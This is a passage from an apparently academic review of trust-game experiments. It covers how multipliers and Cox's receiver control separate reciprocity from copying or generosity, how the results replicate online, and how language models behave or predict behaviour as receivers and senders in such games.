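A researcher can separate copying the amount from returning a fixed third by changing how much the money grows. With multiplier *m*, a sender who sends *x* gives the receiver *mx*. The two rules become *y* = *x* and *y* = *mx*/3, and the person who copies the share returns *mx*²/10. If both players start with $10, the equaliser solves 10 − *x* + *y* = 10 + *mx* − *y*, which gives *y* = (*m* + 1)*x*/2. When the sender sends $5, the returns are:

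| Receiver's rule | *m* = 2 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the same amount | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Return the same share | $5 | $7.50 | $15 |
| Return a fixed third | $3.33 | $5 | $10 |
| Equalise final money | $7.50 | $10 | $17.50 |

At a multiplier of 6, a receiver who returns the amount sent keeps $25 of the $30, and the sender breaks even. A receiver who returns a fixed third gives back twice as much, although the two rules gave the same result at a multiplier of 3. The return ratio distinguishes the two rules whatever amount is sent. It is 1/*m* for the receiver who copies the amount, so it falls from one half to one third to one sixth across the table, while the fixed share stays at one third. The equaliser's ratio also falls, but only from 75 to 58 percent.

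The amount sent has to vary as well. Copying the amount and copying the share both return $5 in the first column, and they agree whenever *x* = 10/*m*. At a multiplier of 6, if the sender sends $5, copying the share differs from equalising by only $2.50, which would be easy to miss in a noisy average. If the sender sends $2 instead, copying the share returns $2.40, while equalising returns $7.

### What people do when the multiplier changes

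Most human evidence comes from comparing separate experiments. *Trust games* reports that receivers sent back less when the multiplier was lower. *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin's earlier version of the analysis, covered 84 replications, all with a multiplier of 2 or 3. Some researchers chose 2 just to cut costs. Receivers returned a larger share at 3 than at 2, even after Johnson and Mislin adjusted for the amount sent and the country.

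This rise in the share returned contradicts the rule of copying the amount sent, which predicts a fall from one half to one third. A receiver who starts with $10 and equalises would also return a smaller share, two thirds instead of three quarters. The other two rules predict no change if the sender sends the same amount. Johnson and Mislin suggest that people are more generous when they feel richer.

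Equalising could still explain the result in experiments where receivers started with nothing. If the sender sends $5, a receiver who equalises returns $2.50 out of $10 at a multiplier of 2 and $5 out of $15 at a multiplier of 3, so the share returned rises from a quarter to a third. *Cultures of Kindness* includes both kinds of experiment. We can't tell from group averages which rule each person used.

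In *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019) varied the multiplier between rounds for each receiver. The 57 receivers played in a brain scanner. Senders believed that the experimenters always multiplied the money by 4, but the true multiplier was 2 in a quarter of the rounds, 4 in half of them and 6 in the rest. The receiver knew both the true multiplier and what the sender believed.

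The secrecy separates a wish to divide the money equally from a wish not to disappoint the sender. If the sender sends all ten tokens, they expect 40 tokens to arrive and, on the researchers' assumption, 20 to come back. The receivers started with no tokens, so the possible rules give these returns:

| Receiver's rule | True multiplier 2 | True multiplier 4 | True multiplier 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
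| Split equally | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Return what the sender expects | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Do whichever of these is cheaper | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Copy the amount | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Van Baar and colleagues fitted a model to each receiver's choices. They classified 24 people as equal splitters, 5 as returning what the sender expected, 21 as switching to whichever of those two rules returned less money, and 7 as greedy. The switchers are a good reason to test multipliers both above and below the one the sender believes is in use, because they look like equal splitters when the multiplier is lower and like people who return what the sender expected when it is higher.

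The equal splitters and switchers make up 45 of the 57 receivers, and neither group behaved as if it were copying the amount. A few of the other 12 could be copiers, since the classification had no category for copying. A constant return would not identify them by itself, because a receiver who meets the sender's expectation also returns the same number of tokens at every multiplier, although a copier would return half as many. The two are less likely to be confused when the sender knows the true multiplier, since the sender's expectation should change with it.

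These rules seem fairly stable. Van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, had the same people play once with multipliers of 2, 4 and 6 and again with 4, 6 and 8. Of 94 receivers, 74 stayed in the same category. In another experiment, the true multiplier was always 4 but the sender's belief about it varied, which drew attention to expectations. Equal splitting remained about as common as before. Receivers' own accounts broadly matched their categories, with equal splitters giving more weight than the others to a 50–50 division.

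Van Baar and colleagues call all of these "reciprocity motives", but a receiver who splits the money equally might do the same if it had arrived by luck. Changing the multiplier cannot show whether they would, so Cox also gave receivers the same money without any decision by the sender.

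## Separating repayment from generosity

A receiver who has $40 while the sender has nothing may give some of it back out of generosity or a dislike of inequality, regardless of how the sender behaved. But economists had cited the money returned in trust games as evidence of reciprocity, and Cox wanted to know how much of it receivers would have given without that motive.

### Three versions of one game

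Cox ran the experiment at the University of Arizona in November 2000. Treatment A was the trust game, with $10 for each player and a multiplier of 3. The other two treatments each removed one player's decision:

| Treatment | Sender's decision | Receiver's decision | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the trust game | Send $0 to $10 | Return any part of the tripled money | 32 |
| B | Send $0 to $10 | None | 30 |
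| C, the receiver control | None | Return any part of the additional money | 32 |

In treatment B, senders knew that receivers could not return any money, so their reason for sending money could not have been trust that the receiver would return some.

In treatment C the experimenters divided the money in advance, copying the divisions that senders in treatment A had created. For example, a sender in A who sent $5 had $5 left, and the receiver then had $25. One pair in C therefore started with $5 and $25, and the person with $25 could hand over up to $15. The 32 receivers in C had the same options as the 32 receivers in A, but nobody had done them a favour.

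Cox did not tell the people in C where the divisions came from. A receiver who knew that a generous stranger in another session was responsible for the money might have wanted to pass the favour on.

### What a larger return in A would mean

Suppose a receiver cares only about how much money the two players finish with. If the sender sends *x* and the receiver returns *y*, write *u* for how much the receiver likes the result, with the receiver's own money first:

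*u*(10 + 3*x* − *y*, 10 − *x* + *y*)

A selfish receiver likes *y* = 0 best, an equaliser likes *y* = 2*x* best, and a generous person may prefer something else. Whatever the preference, the best choice is the same in A and C because the options are the same. Cox therefore concludes that a receiver is reciprocating if, for the same *x*,

*y*(A) > *y*(C)

Such a receiver returns more than concern for the final amounts can explain. The test for trust works the same way. If senders send more when the receiver can return something, so that *x*(A) > *x*(B), generosity alone does not explain how much they send.

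When the sender sends $10, so that the receiver has $40 and the sender has nothing, some possible rules give these returns:

| Receiver's rule | Return in A | Return in C |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $0 | $0 |
| Equalise final money | $20 | $20 |
| Return a fixed third | $10 | $10 |
| Repay kindness, otherwise keep everything | More than $0 | $0 |
| Return the same amount | $10 | No move to copy |

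The control can identify the equaliser and the receiver who always returns a third, which changing the multiplier could not do, but it can't identify a copier. In C the sender makes no move, so a copier has no number to repeat and may well return nothing. A and C would then differ even though kindness played no part. A researcher who wants to rule out both copying and unconditional generosity has to vary the multiplier and run the control. Copying probably doesn't explain Cox's own results, since so few of his receivers returned exactly what the sender had sent.

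### What Cox found

Senders sent an average of $5.97 in A and $3.63 in B. All three of Cox's statistical tests gave *p* = 0.010 for this difference, which is good evidence of trust. The results in B are also good evidence of generosity, because 19 of the 30 senders gave money to a stranger who could not repay them.

Receivers returned an average of $4.94 in A and $2.06 in C. In C, 13 of the 32 gave something, even though each dollar they gave cost them a dollar. If we take the two averages at face value, receivers in the trust game would have given about 42 percent of what they returned without any favour from the sender, and the other $2.88 was reciprocity.

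The evidence for that $2.88 is weaker than the evidence for trust, and the tests disagreed about it:

| Test | What it compares | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| *t*-test, one-tailed | The average returns | 0.018 |
| Mann–Whitney, one-tailed | Whether returns in A tend to rank above those in C | 0.061 |
| Epps–Singleton | The whole distributions, for any kind of difference | 0.219 |

The disagreement probably arises because about half of the receivers in each group returned nothing, while a few large returns raised the average in A. There were 15 zeros in A, including six receivers whose senders had sent nothing, and 19 in C. Three receivers in A returned $20 and one returned $17, and these four account for almost half of all the money returned. The *t*-test takes the size of these returns into account, while a rank-based test uses only their order.

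Cox's averages and standard deviations give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 20 cents to $5.60 for the difference. Reciprocity could therefore have been the main reason for returning money or a very minor one.

The difference was clearest after large gifts. Five of the 13 receivers in A whose senders sent all $10 returned at least $10, compared with one of the 13 matching receivers in C. After small gifts the pattern seems to have reversed. In three of the four cases where a sender in A sent between $1 and $4, the matching receiver in C returned more than the receiver in A. Four cases are weak evidence, but a reciprocator might well behave this way. By Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure, sending $2 out of a possible $10 can be unkind, and a receiver who resents it has a reason to give less than they would to someone who had made no choice.

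If that is right, an average over all gifts understates how much receivers respond to their treatment, because the rewards and punishments partly cancel. It would be better to compare A and C separately for each amount. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, took a step in this direction by extending Cox's design with the strategy method, in which players say in advance what they would do in each possible situation. This let them account for how unequal the two players' money was before the receiver chose, which in an ordinary trust game depends on the sender. After accounting for this inequality, they found evidence of reciprocity.

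### The same experiment online

Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. They used the same numbers of pairs as Cox but gave each player $1 instead of $10. Dividing the amounts sent by the starting money, and the amounts returned by the tripled money, makes the two experiments comparable:

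| | Cox, $10 stakes | Mayo and colleagues, $1 stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Sent in A | 60% | 62% |
| Sent in B | 36% | 36% |
| Returned in A | 28% | 34% |
| Returned in C | 12% | 29% |

Online senders behaved almost identically to Cox's, but online receivers were a little more generous than his after a sender had trusted them (A) and far more generous in the control, where no sender had (C). They gave an average of 63 cents in A and 54 cents in C, and none of the three tests found a significant difference between the two (*p* = 0.239, 0.307 and 0.796).

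Mayo and colleagues also counted the receivers who returned exactly a third of the tripled money, which is the amount originally sent. Of the 27 receivers in each treatment who had anything to return, six did this in A and eight in C. The eight in C had no sender's move to copy, so this return probably appeals to people for some other reason. In C, it brings the other person back to exactly $1.

Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity: A Replication*, found the same pattern among Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Senders again sent less when receivers could not return anything. Receivers who got the money automatically did not return significantly less than those whose partners had chosen to send it. They call their study the first replication outside a university sample, although the Mechanical Turk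 experiment came earlier.

Two failures to find the effect are a reason to doubt it, but the Mechanical Turk result is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Receivers there returned 9 cents more in A than in C for each dollar of starting money, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −20 to 38 cents. That range includes Cox's difference of 29 cents. Even if Cox's estimate were exactly right, an experiment of the same size would miss the effect about three times in ten. If the true difference were half as large, a researcher would need about 170 receivers in each treatment for an 80 percent chance of finding it.

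Mayo and colleagues looked for an explanation in how people took part online. About half of those who started the experiment dropped out, but at similar points in B, where the result replicated, and in C, where it did not. Scores on a quiz about the instructions made no difference either. When the researchers adjusted for how long each person waited and how fast they decided, they found weak signs of reciprocity (*p* = 0.070). They had already tried several models by then, so this is a hint at most.

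The participants may differ. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2021) compared students in a laboratory with people from Prolific and Mechanical Turk in several games, including two prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. The students cooperated much less in one dilemma than in the other, as earlier studies had found, but neither online group did. Prolific also had the largest share of people who cooperated in every game. A group with many unconditional cooperators would return a lot of money in C, leaving less room for a difference between C and A.

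The smaller stakes are another possible cause, since the Mechanical Turk experiment changed both the stakes and the setting. Mayo (2023), in *Revisiting Trust and Reciprocity*, registered a plan to separate the two by running the $1 game in person and online, with 94 pairs in each setting. The registration lists no results.

### Does the control change only one thing?

Cox's test assumes that people have the same preferences in all three treatments. A referee of the paper objected that participants might see the treatments as very different situations, even if an economist would not. A trust game may remind receivers of a loan or a joint investment, while treatment C may seem more like sharing a windfall with somebody less lucky, and people judge fairness differently in each. The difference between A and C would then show that people follow different rules of thumb in the two treatments,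 not necessarily that they respond to the sender's kindness. Cox left the question to later researchers.

The objection has some support. Detemple studied how people perceive trust games and dictator games, in which one player divides some money. Perceptions varied from person to person and with the order of the games, and they were related to how people played. Two groups of receivers could therefore play differently because they had different ideas of what the game was about.

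At least two motives other than gratitude could produce a larger return in A. Receivers may feel that part of the money still belongs to the sender because it began as the sender's, even if the sender had selfish reasons for sending it. They may also be reluctant to disappoint a sender who has given up $10 and probably hopes for something back. Some of the receivers whom Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey studied did seem to return what they thought the sender expected. In C nobody has made an investment, so receivers have less to feel guilty about.

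A finer control would keep the sender's $10 in the game but let somebody else decide how much of it to send. The money would still come from the sender, who could still hope to get some back, but the sender would have done nothing kind. Cox describes a similar 1995 experiment by Blount using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Blount compared ordinary offers with offers chosen at random or by an outsider. People rejected random offers less often than ordinary ones. They rejected an outsider's offers either less often or about as often, depending on how Blount asked for decisions. This suggests that people care whether somebody is to blame for a low offer, but the experiment tested punishment, and people may be quicker to blame than to thank.

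The same objection applies to language models, perhaps more strongly, because a model has only the description of the game to go on. A prompt for C necessarily describes a different situation from a prompt for A. If only the prompt for A contains words such as "invest" and "return", the wording alone could cause a difference in behavior.

### The same person in several games

Cox compared different groups of people, so his averages can't show whether the receivers who returned money would have given it to anybody. Ashraf and colleagues addressed this by having 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States each play several games. Every student played a dictator game, dividing 100 units of currency with a person who had none, and a trust game, as either sender or receiver. Each unit was worth $1 in the United States, though only a few randomly chosen players received their winnings.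 Receivers said in advance how much they would return for every amount the sender might send.

The researchers then looked for what predicted the share that each receiver returned:

return ratio = α + β × (money received) + γ × (amount given in the dictator game) + controls

They took a positive β, meaning that receivers return a larger share of larger sums, as a sign of reciprocity. They took a positive γ, meaning that people who give more in the dictator game also return more in the trust game, as a sign of unconditional kindness. Receivers returned 27 percent of the money on average. Unconditional kindness explained most of the variation between them, and reciprocity played a comparatively small role.

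This agrees with the online experiments, but β is a poor measure of reciprocity. A receiver who returned a third of whatever a sender chose to send, but nothing when the same money came by chance, would clearly be reciprocating but would have a β of zero. The ratio can also rise for receivers who only want equal payoffs, because receivers in this experiment started with no money.

The dictator game isn't a proper control for the receiver either, because the players' money is divided differently. The dictator has 100 units and the other person has none. In the trust game, a receiver whose partner sends 10 units has 30, while the sender still has 90. Someone who shares generously as the dictator may reasonably keep all 30 units as the receiver. Ashraf and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated the analysis, assuming that each person wants the same ratio between the two players' money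 in both games. That assumption fitted 53 percent of the students.

The best design would combine the two approaches by having each receiver play both A and C at the same holdings. This is awkward with people, because someone who has just played one version may try to be consistent in the other. The problem doesn't arise with language models if each game is sent in a separate request, so researchers can run the same model on both versions hundreds of times, as some have begun to do.

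### What a human baseline can be

Studies of language models often judge a model by how closely it matches people. This works for the ordinary trust game, although human results vary between experiments. Receivers returned 27 percent of the money in the three-country experiment, 28 percent in Cox's, 34 percent on Mechanical Turk and about 37 percent across the experiments that Johnson and Mislin collected. The procedure also affects how much people return. In *Auctioning the Right to Trust and Reciprocate* (2026), players had to bid for a place in the game, and their returns were near the bottom of the range from comparable experiments.

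An average also hides how much people differ. *Reciprocity Effects in the Trust Game* classified 50 of 192 people, or 26 percent, as free riders. A model that always returned 30 percent would match the human average but behave unlike almost any group of humans. A better baseline would give the proportion of people who follow each rule. Van Baar and colleagues found that these proportions were similar across three groups of participants.

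There is no settled human figure for the receiver control. Cox's receivers returned 12 percent of the money when nobody had done them a favour, and those on Mechanical Turk returned 29 percent. The gap between A and C, which is what matters for reciprocity, was 16 percentage points in one experiment and 5 in the other. The human figures for A and C have to come from the same kind of people, with the same stakes and instructions, because taking them from different studies could produce a misleading gap.

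Matching only the direction of a human result has the same problem. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can stand in for human participants, includes the original trust game and checks whether the agents reproduce the direction of its effects. But it isn't clear that people reliably return different amounts in A and C. A model that returned far more in A would resemble the Arizona students, and one that returned about the same in both would resemble the Mechanical Turk workers. Both would match a human result, but only the first would show any sign of reciprocity.

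## Language models as receivers of trust

The first chatbots to play the receiver returned more money than people do. Later studies tested many more models, but often had them predict what a person would return. No published experiment with models appears to include a receiver control, so the reasons for their generosity are still unclear.

### Returning $100 out of $150

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT, one using GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, play six games. Each version played every role 30 times, in separate sessions. They compared the models' choices with those of 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. Their trust game calls the sender the "investor" and the receiver the "banker".

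As bankers, both chatbots returned more on average than people did. Many people kept everything, which is the most profitable choice, but neither chatbot ever did. Both models are now very old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

GPT-4 also did well in a kind of Turing test. The researchers repeatedly drew one of its choices and one person's choice, and checked which was more common among people. In the banker's role, GPT-4's choices were at least as typical as a random person's. However, this test rewards a player for always making a popular choice. Mei and colleagues point out that a chatbot that did so would never lose, even though people's choices vary widely.

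Across the six games, the chatbots behaved roughly as if they were maximising the average of their own payoff and their partner's. That can't explain how much they returned as bankers, because each dollar a banker returns only moves from one player to the other and leaves the average unchanged.

The models' choices also depended on factors unrelated to how their partner had treated them. They became more generous when asked to explain their choices or told that a third party would be watching. Playing the other role first also changed their behaviour.

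Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, repeated the games with five families of chatbots and collected 50 answers from each model in each game. As bankers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to return $100. The investor had sent $50 out of $100, which had grown to $150, so the chatbots were returning the original investment and half the profit. Other rules give smaller returns:

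| Banker's rule | Return | Investor ends with | Banker ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $0 | $50 | $150 |
| Return the same amount | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| Return a fixed third | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| Equalise final money | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| Return the same share | $75 | $125 | $75 |
| Return the investment and half the profit | $100 | $150 | $50 |

Simple copying therefore doesn't explain a return of $100. A dislike of inequality doesn't explain it either, because that return leaves the investor with three times as much as the banker. Most of the chatbots split the money evenly in the dictator game, where they had $100 to divide with somebody who had done nothing for them, but a chatbot that wanted equal payoffs in both games would have returned only $50 as the banker.

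Something about the trust game seems to have made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more generous. They may have been grateful, or they may have been following a business convention, since partners in a venture often pay back the capital and then share the profit. The wording of such a game can encourage this. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), the banker's prompt includes the phrase "settle the investment" and describes the $150 as the initial investment plus profit. A model could follow the convention because of this wording, without caring that the investor had trusted it.

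An investment of $50 is also a poor choice for detecting reciprocity, because three of the rules in the table give the same return for it. Sending half the money is also neither kind nor unkind by Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure, so a reciprocator would have nothing to repay. Asking the same models about investments of $10 and $100 would have been more informative.

### Predicting what somebody else will return

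Yan, Zhu and Zhu tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Their main prompt asks the model to imagine that it is a behavioural economist studying pairs of players. It shows the results for five pairs and asks what fraction of 100 tokens a new receiver will return. The model is predicting another player's choice rather than playing the trust game itself, so it has no money to keep or give back.

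The method, called iterated in-context learning, tries to find out what a model expects before it sees any evidence:

1. The model sees five past exchanges, in which the senders sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9 and the experimenters tripled the money.
2. It predicts the fraction that a new receiver will return.
3. A program generates five new exchanges with the same amounts sent, using the predicted fraction as the chance that a receiver returns each dollar.
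4. The model sees only these new exchanges and makes another prediction.

Yan and colleagues repeated this for 30 rounds. They ran 30 chains from each of nine starting fractions between 0.1 and 0.9, for a total of 270 chains per model.

The procedure works because each prediction combines the evidence with what the model already believed. Suppose the model's initial belief follows a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a fraction, with parameters α and β. The five receivers get $75 in total, so the model's best prediction is

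predicted fraction = (α + dollars returned) / (α + β + 75)

For example, if the initial belief has a mean of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114, the figures Yan and colleagues use for people, α is about 6.3 and β about 10.7. If the first five receivers return $60 of the $75, or 80 percent, the model predicts 72 percent. The next five receivers return about 72 percent, so the model next predicts about 66 percent. Each round moves the prediction almost a fifth of the remaining distance to 37.2 percent, so after 30 rounds the first receivers' 80 percent hardly affects it.

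The average should therefore be reliable if the model reasons in roughly this way, but the spread is less reliable. In theory, the chain reproduces the whole initial belief only if the model draws each answer at random from the fractions it considers plausible. A model that always gave its best guess, as the formula assumes, would produce a standard deviation of about 0.08 in this example, but the true figure was 0.114.

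GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human figures. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that receivers would return less. The predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, which may reflect two kinds of receiver.

The human spread of 0.114 comes from Johnson and Mislin's collection of experiments and probably measures how much the averages differ between experiments. Individual receivers vary far more, as Cox's did. So a model that matched this distribution would capture how a typical experiment turns out, but not how much people differ from one another.

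Even if a model predicted perfectly how much people return, this would not show whether the model itself reciprocates. A completely selfish player could know that people return about 37 percent on average, and a generous player could expect others to be selfish.

In a smaller test, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play the receiver and choose how much to return. They showed it one past exchange instead of five, kept the multiplier at 3 and varied the investment from $0 to $8. They then checked whether its initial beliefs, combined with the past exchange, predicted what it would return:

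| Initial belief used for the prediction | Correlation with GPT-4.1's returns | Typical error in the return ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Every fraction equally likely | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| The human distribution | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1's own distribution | 0.82 | 0.12 |

GPT-4.1's own distribution gave slightly better predictions than the others. The first row shows the predictions of someone who thinks every fraction is equally likely and so relies almost entirely on the past exchange. This person predicts 50 percent if a previous receiver returned $6 out of $12, and about 7 percent if that receiver returned nothing. Even these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with what GPT-4.1 returned.

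GPT-4.1 seems to have returned more when it had seen another receiver return more. This is conformity rather than reciprocity, because the earlier receiver had done nothing for GPT-4.1. The test doesn't isolate GPT-4.1's response to its own sender. Yan and colleagues report how well their predictions fit, but not how much GPT-4.1 returned for each amount sent.

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 received descriptions of different kinds of player. Its predictions changed in line with stereotypes about how warm and competent such people are, which isn't reciprocity either.

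Researchers have mostly asked more recent models to imitate people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. In one task, each model reads the instructions for a game and simulates how a population of people would play the first round. The score is the distance between the simulated choices and those of real MobLab players, so lower is better. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.7, GPT-5.6 Sol 24.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 21.3. A perfect simulation would score about 2, because samples of people vary randomly.

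Across nine tasks, Claude Opus 5 reproduced an average of 53 percent of the human standard deviation and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70 percent, so both understated how much people vary. This matters to social scientists who want to use models in place of participants. These figures don't measure how much Claude Opus 5 would return if it were playing for itself.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

In Affonso's study, the models did make their own choices. He collected 51,906 matches in two experiments. In the first, 16 mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, with five matches planned per combination. In the second, nine of the more capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google played only the programs, with one match per combination.

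Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Reciprocity index | Rounds after each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 | 469 and 179 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 | 3,066 and 1,875 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 0.60 | 472 and 248 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 0.28 | 1,339 and 1,208 |
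| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 | 1,043 and 2,359 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 | 1,157 and 1,957 |

Claude Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat, which is consistent with either copying or reciprocity. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, whatever its partner did. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner had defected, which neither copying nor reciprocity would predict.

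Affonso combined ten games to get these figures, though they look like results from the prisoner's dilemma. Four were versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three involved paying into a common pot. The other three involved a shared resource, a restaurant bill split equally and a bar that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded.

In some of these games, a selfish player might appear to repay harm with kindness. In the shared-resource game, each player takes up to 50 units, and both get nothing if they take more than 70 in total. If the partner took 45 units in the last round and seems likely to do so again, the most profitable choice is to take 25, which would look like restraint in response to greed. Similarly, a player who expects the bar to be crowded again does better by staying home.

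This could explain some of LLaMA's strange pattern. It can't explain every case, because Han and colleagues found a negative response to cooperation in a Qwen model that played only the prisoner's dilemma. Separate figures for each of Affonso's games would help settle the question.

The results for the more capable models are also imprecise because each combination played only one match. Affonso calls Gemini 3 Pro a "grudge-holder" because it cooperated after only 2.8 percent of defections (5 rounds out of 181), and Claude Opus 4.5 a "strict reciprocator" because it did so after 4.1 percent (7 out of 172). Affonso also classifies GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator at 1.5 percent, despite setting the upper limit for grudge-holders at 3 percent. The large differences, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, are much more reliable.

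The last of the ten rounds separates models that otherwise look similar:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

According to Affonso, people usually cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro never did, although its reciprocity index was 0.75, so its earlier cooperation may have been selfish. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in last rounds as it had before. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. A model that merely copied its partner would also have kept cooperating.

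### What Affonso's trust games measured

Affonso's 38 games include the original trust game and a ten-round version. For these he reports a trust index, which ranges from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. He describes it as a "normalised measure of trusting behaviour" on a scale from 0 to 1 but gives no formula. The sender does the trusting, so a high score is not evidence that a model repays trust as the receiver.

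LLaMA 3.3 70B shows that a model's trust index does not always reflect whether it reciprocates. Its trust index was 0.59, slightly above the average of 0.57 for Anthropic's six models, but it was the only one of the 25 models that cooperated less after cooperation than after defection.

Affonso also recorded the share of the money that receivers returned, but he doesn't report how this share changed with the amount sent. According to the paper, the choices from every round are publicly available, so another researcher could calculate this. A share that rose with the amount sent would rule out both returning the same amount and returning a fixed third. A constant third would fit either rule, because his game triples the amount sent.

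The public data would be least useful for the more capable models. Each of them played against each program only once per game, and Affonso wrote only three programs specifically for trust games. In the ten-round version, a receiver also has a selfish reason to return money.

### The control that nobody has run

Cox gave receivers the same amounts as in the trust game, but without any decision by a sender. No published study appears to have done this, or varied the multiplier, with a language model as the receiver. Researchers have tried similar changes only with models as senders.

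*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) pairs the trust game with what it calls a dictator game, citing Cox for both. In the latter, the sender knows that the receiver can't return anything, so it is Cox's treatment B rather than the receiver control. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) uses the same pair of games with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

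The model being tested only decides how much to send in both *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025). The first study's trust game prompt has a blank for the multiplier, so the researchers can easily change it. In the second study, one player offers to give back up to two or up to five times what it receives.

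*Social Priors* (2026) comes closest to Cox's idea. It showed models a record of past exchanges and, in one condition, said that a random device rather than a person had decided the returns. The amounts stayed the same, so the only difference was whether the other player had chosen them. Here too the model was the sender, but the same method would work for receivers. One prompt could say that the other player chose to send $5, and another that a random draw had taken $5 of the other player's money and sent it.

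Unlike Cox's control, this one could also identify a copier, because both prompts contain the same number. A model that repeats the number it sees would return $5 in both cases. An equaliser would also return the same amount in both, while a model that repays kindness would return more when the other player had made a generous choice. The prompts would differ by only a few words, which reduces the risk that talk of investments and profits causes any difference in the amount returned.

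The experiment would be cheap. Testing every whole-dollar amount from $1 to $10 with multipliers of 2, 3 and 6 and both prompts, and asking each question 100 times, would take 6,000 requests. Affonso paid about 15 cents per match for Claude Opus 4.6, his most expensive model, and most matches lasted ten rounds. At that price, 6,000 single decisions would cost roughly $90.

The newest models need testing most, because no published study appears to report how much any model released since mid-2026 returns when it plays the receiver on its own behalf, and results from older models are a poor guide. In Affonso's cooperation games, the cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent in version 2.0 to 56.8 percent in version 3, while that of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano.

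## Language models as senders: more trust after a good return

In a one-shot trust game, the sender moves first and so has no favour to repay. In repeated play, if the receiver returns a generous share in one round, the sender can repay it by sending more in the next. But a sender who only wants money would also send more, because it can expect to earn more from a generous receiver.

### Gratitude or a good investment

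Suppose a sender with $10 sends *x* and expects the receiver to return a share *q* of the tripled money. The sender then expects to finish the round with

10 − *x* + 3*qx* = 10 + (3*q* − 1)*x*

A sender who cares only about money should therefore send everything if *q* is above one third and nothing if it is below. Model senders often choose these extremes. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, they mostly invested nothing, the whole budget or a simple fraction of it.

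To allow for kindness, let *g* be the value that the sender puts on a dollar for the receiver, compared with a dollar for itself. The receiver keeps 3(1 − *q*)*x*, so the sender now tries to maximize

10 + [3*q* − 1 + 3*g*(1 − *q*)]*x*

After a good return, the sender may transfer more for two reasons. It may now expect the receiver to be generous again, which raises *q* and is a forecast. It may also now wish the receiver well, which raises *g* and is repayment. (If *g* is positive but doesn't depend on what the receiver did, the sender is unconditionally generous.)

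Copying can have the same result. Suppose the sender first sends $4 and the receiver always returns half of the tripled money. A sender who copies the amount returned gets back $6 and sends $6, gets back $9 and sends $9, then reaches the $10 limit. A copier's transfers grow whenever the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled money, which is also when sending is profitable.

So rising transfers alone say very little about a sender's motive. A researcher would have to change the game:

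| Change to the game | Sender who forecasts | Sender who repays | Sender who copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver can't return anything in the next round | Sends nothing | Sends more if the receiver has been generous | Sends the amount it last got back |
| A random device, not the receiver, chose the earlier returns | Sends the same, if it expects the same return | Sends less | Sends the same |
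| The earlier returns went to other senders | Sends the same, if it expects the same return | Sends less | Has no return of its own to repeat |

The first change is hard to interpret because a generous return also makes the sender richer, and richer senders may give more to anybody. Letting the sender choose between its old partner and a stranger would address this, since only the old partner has earned any gratitude.

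### GPT-4 when nothing can come back

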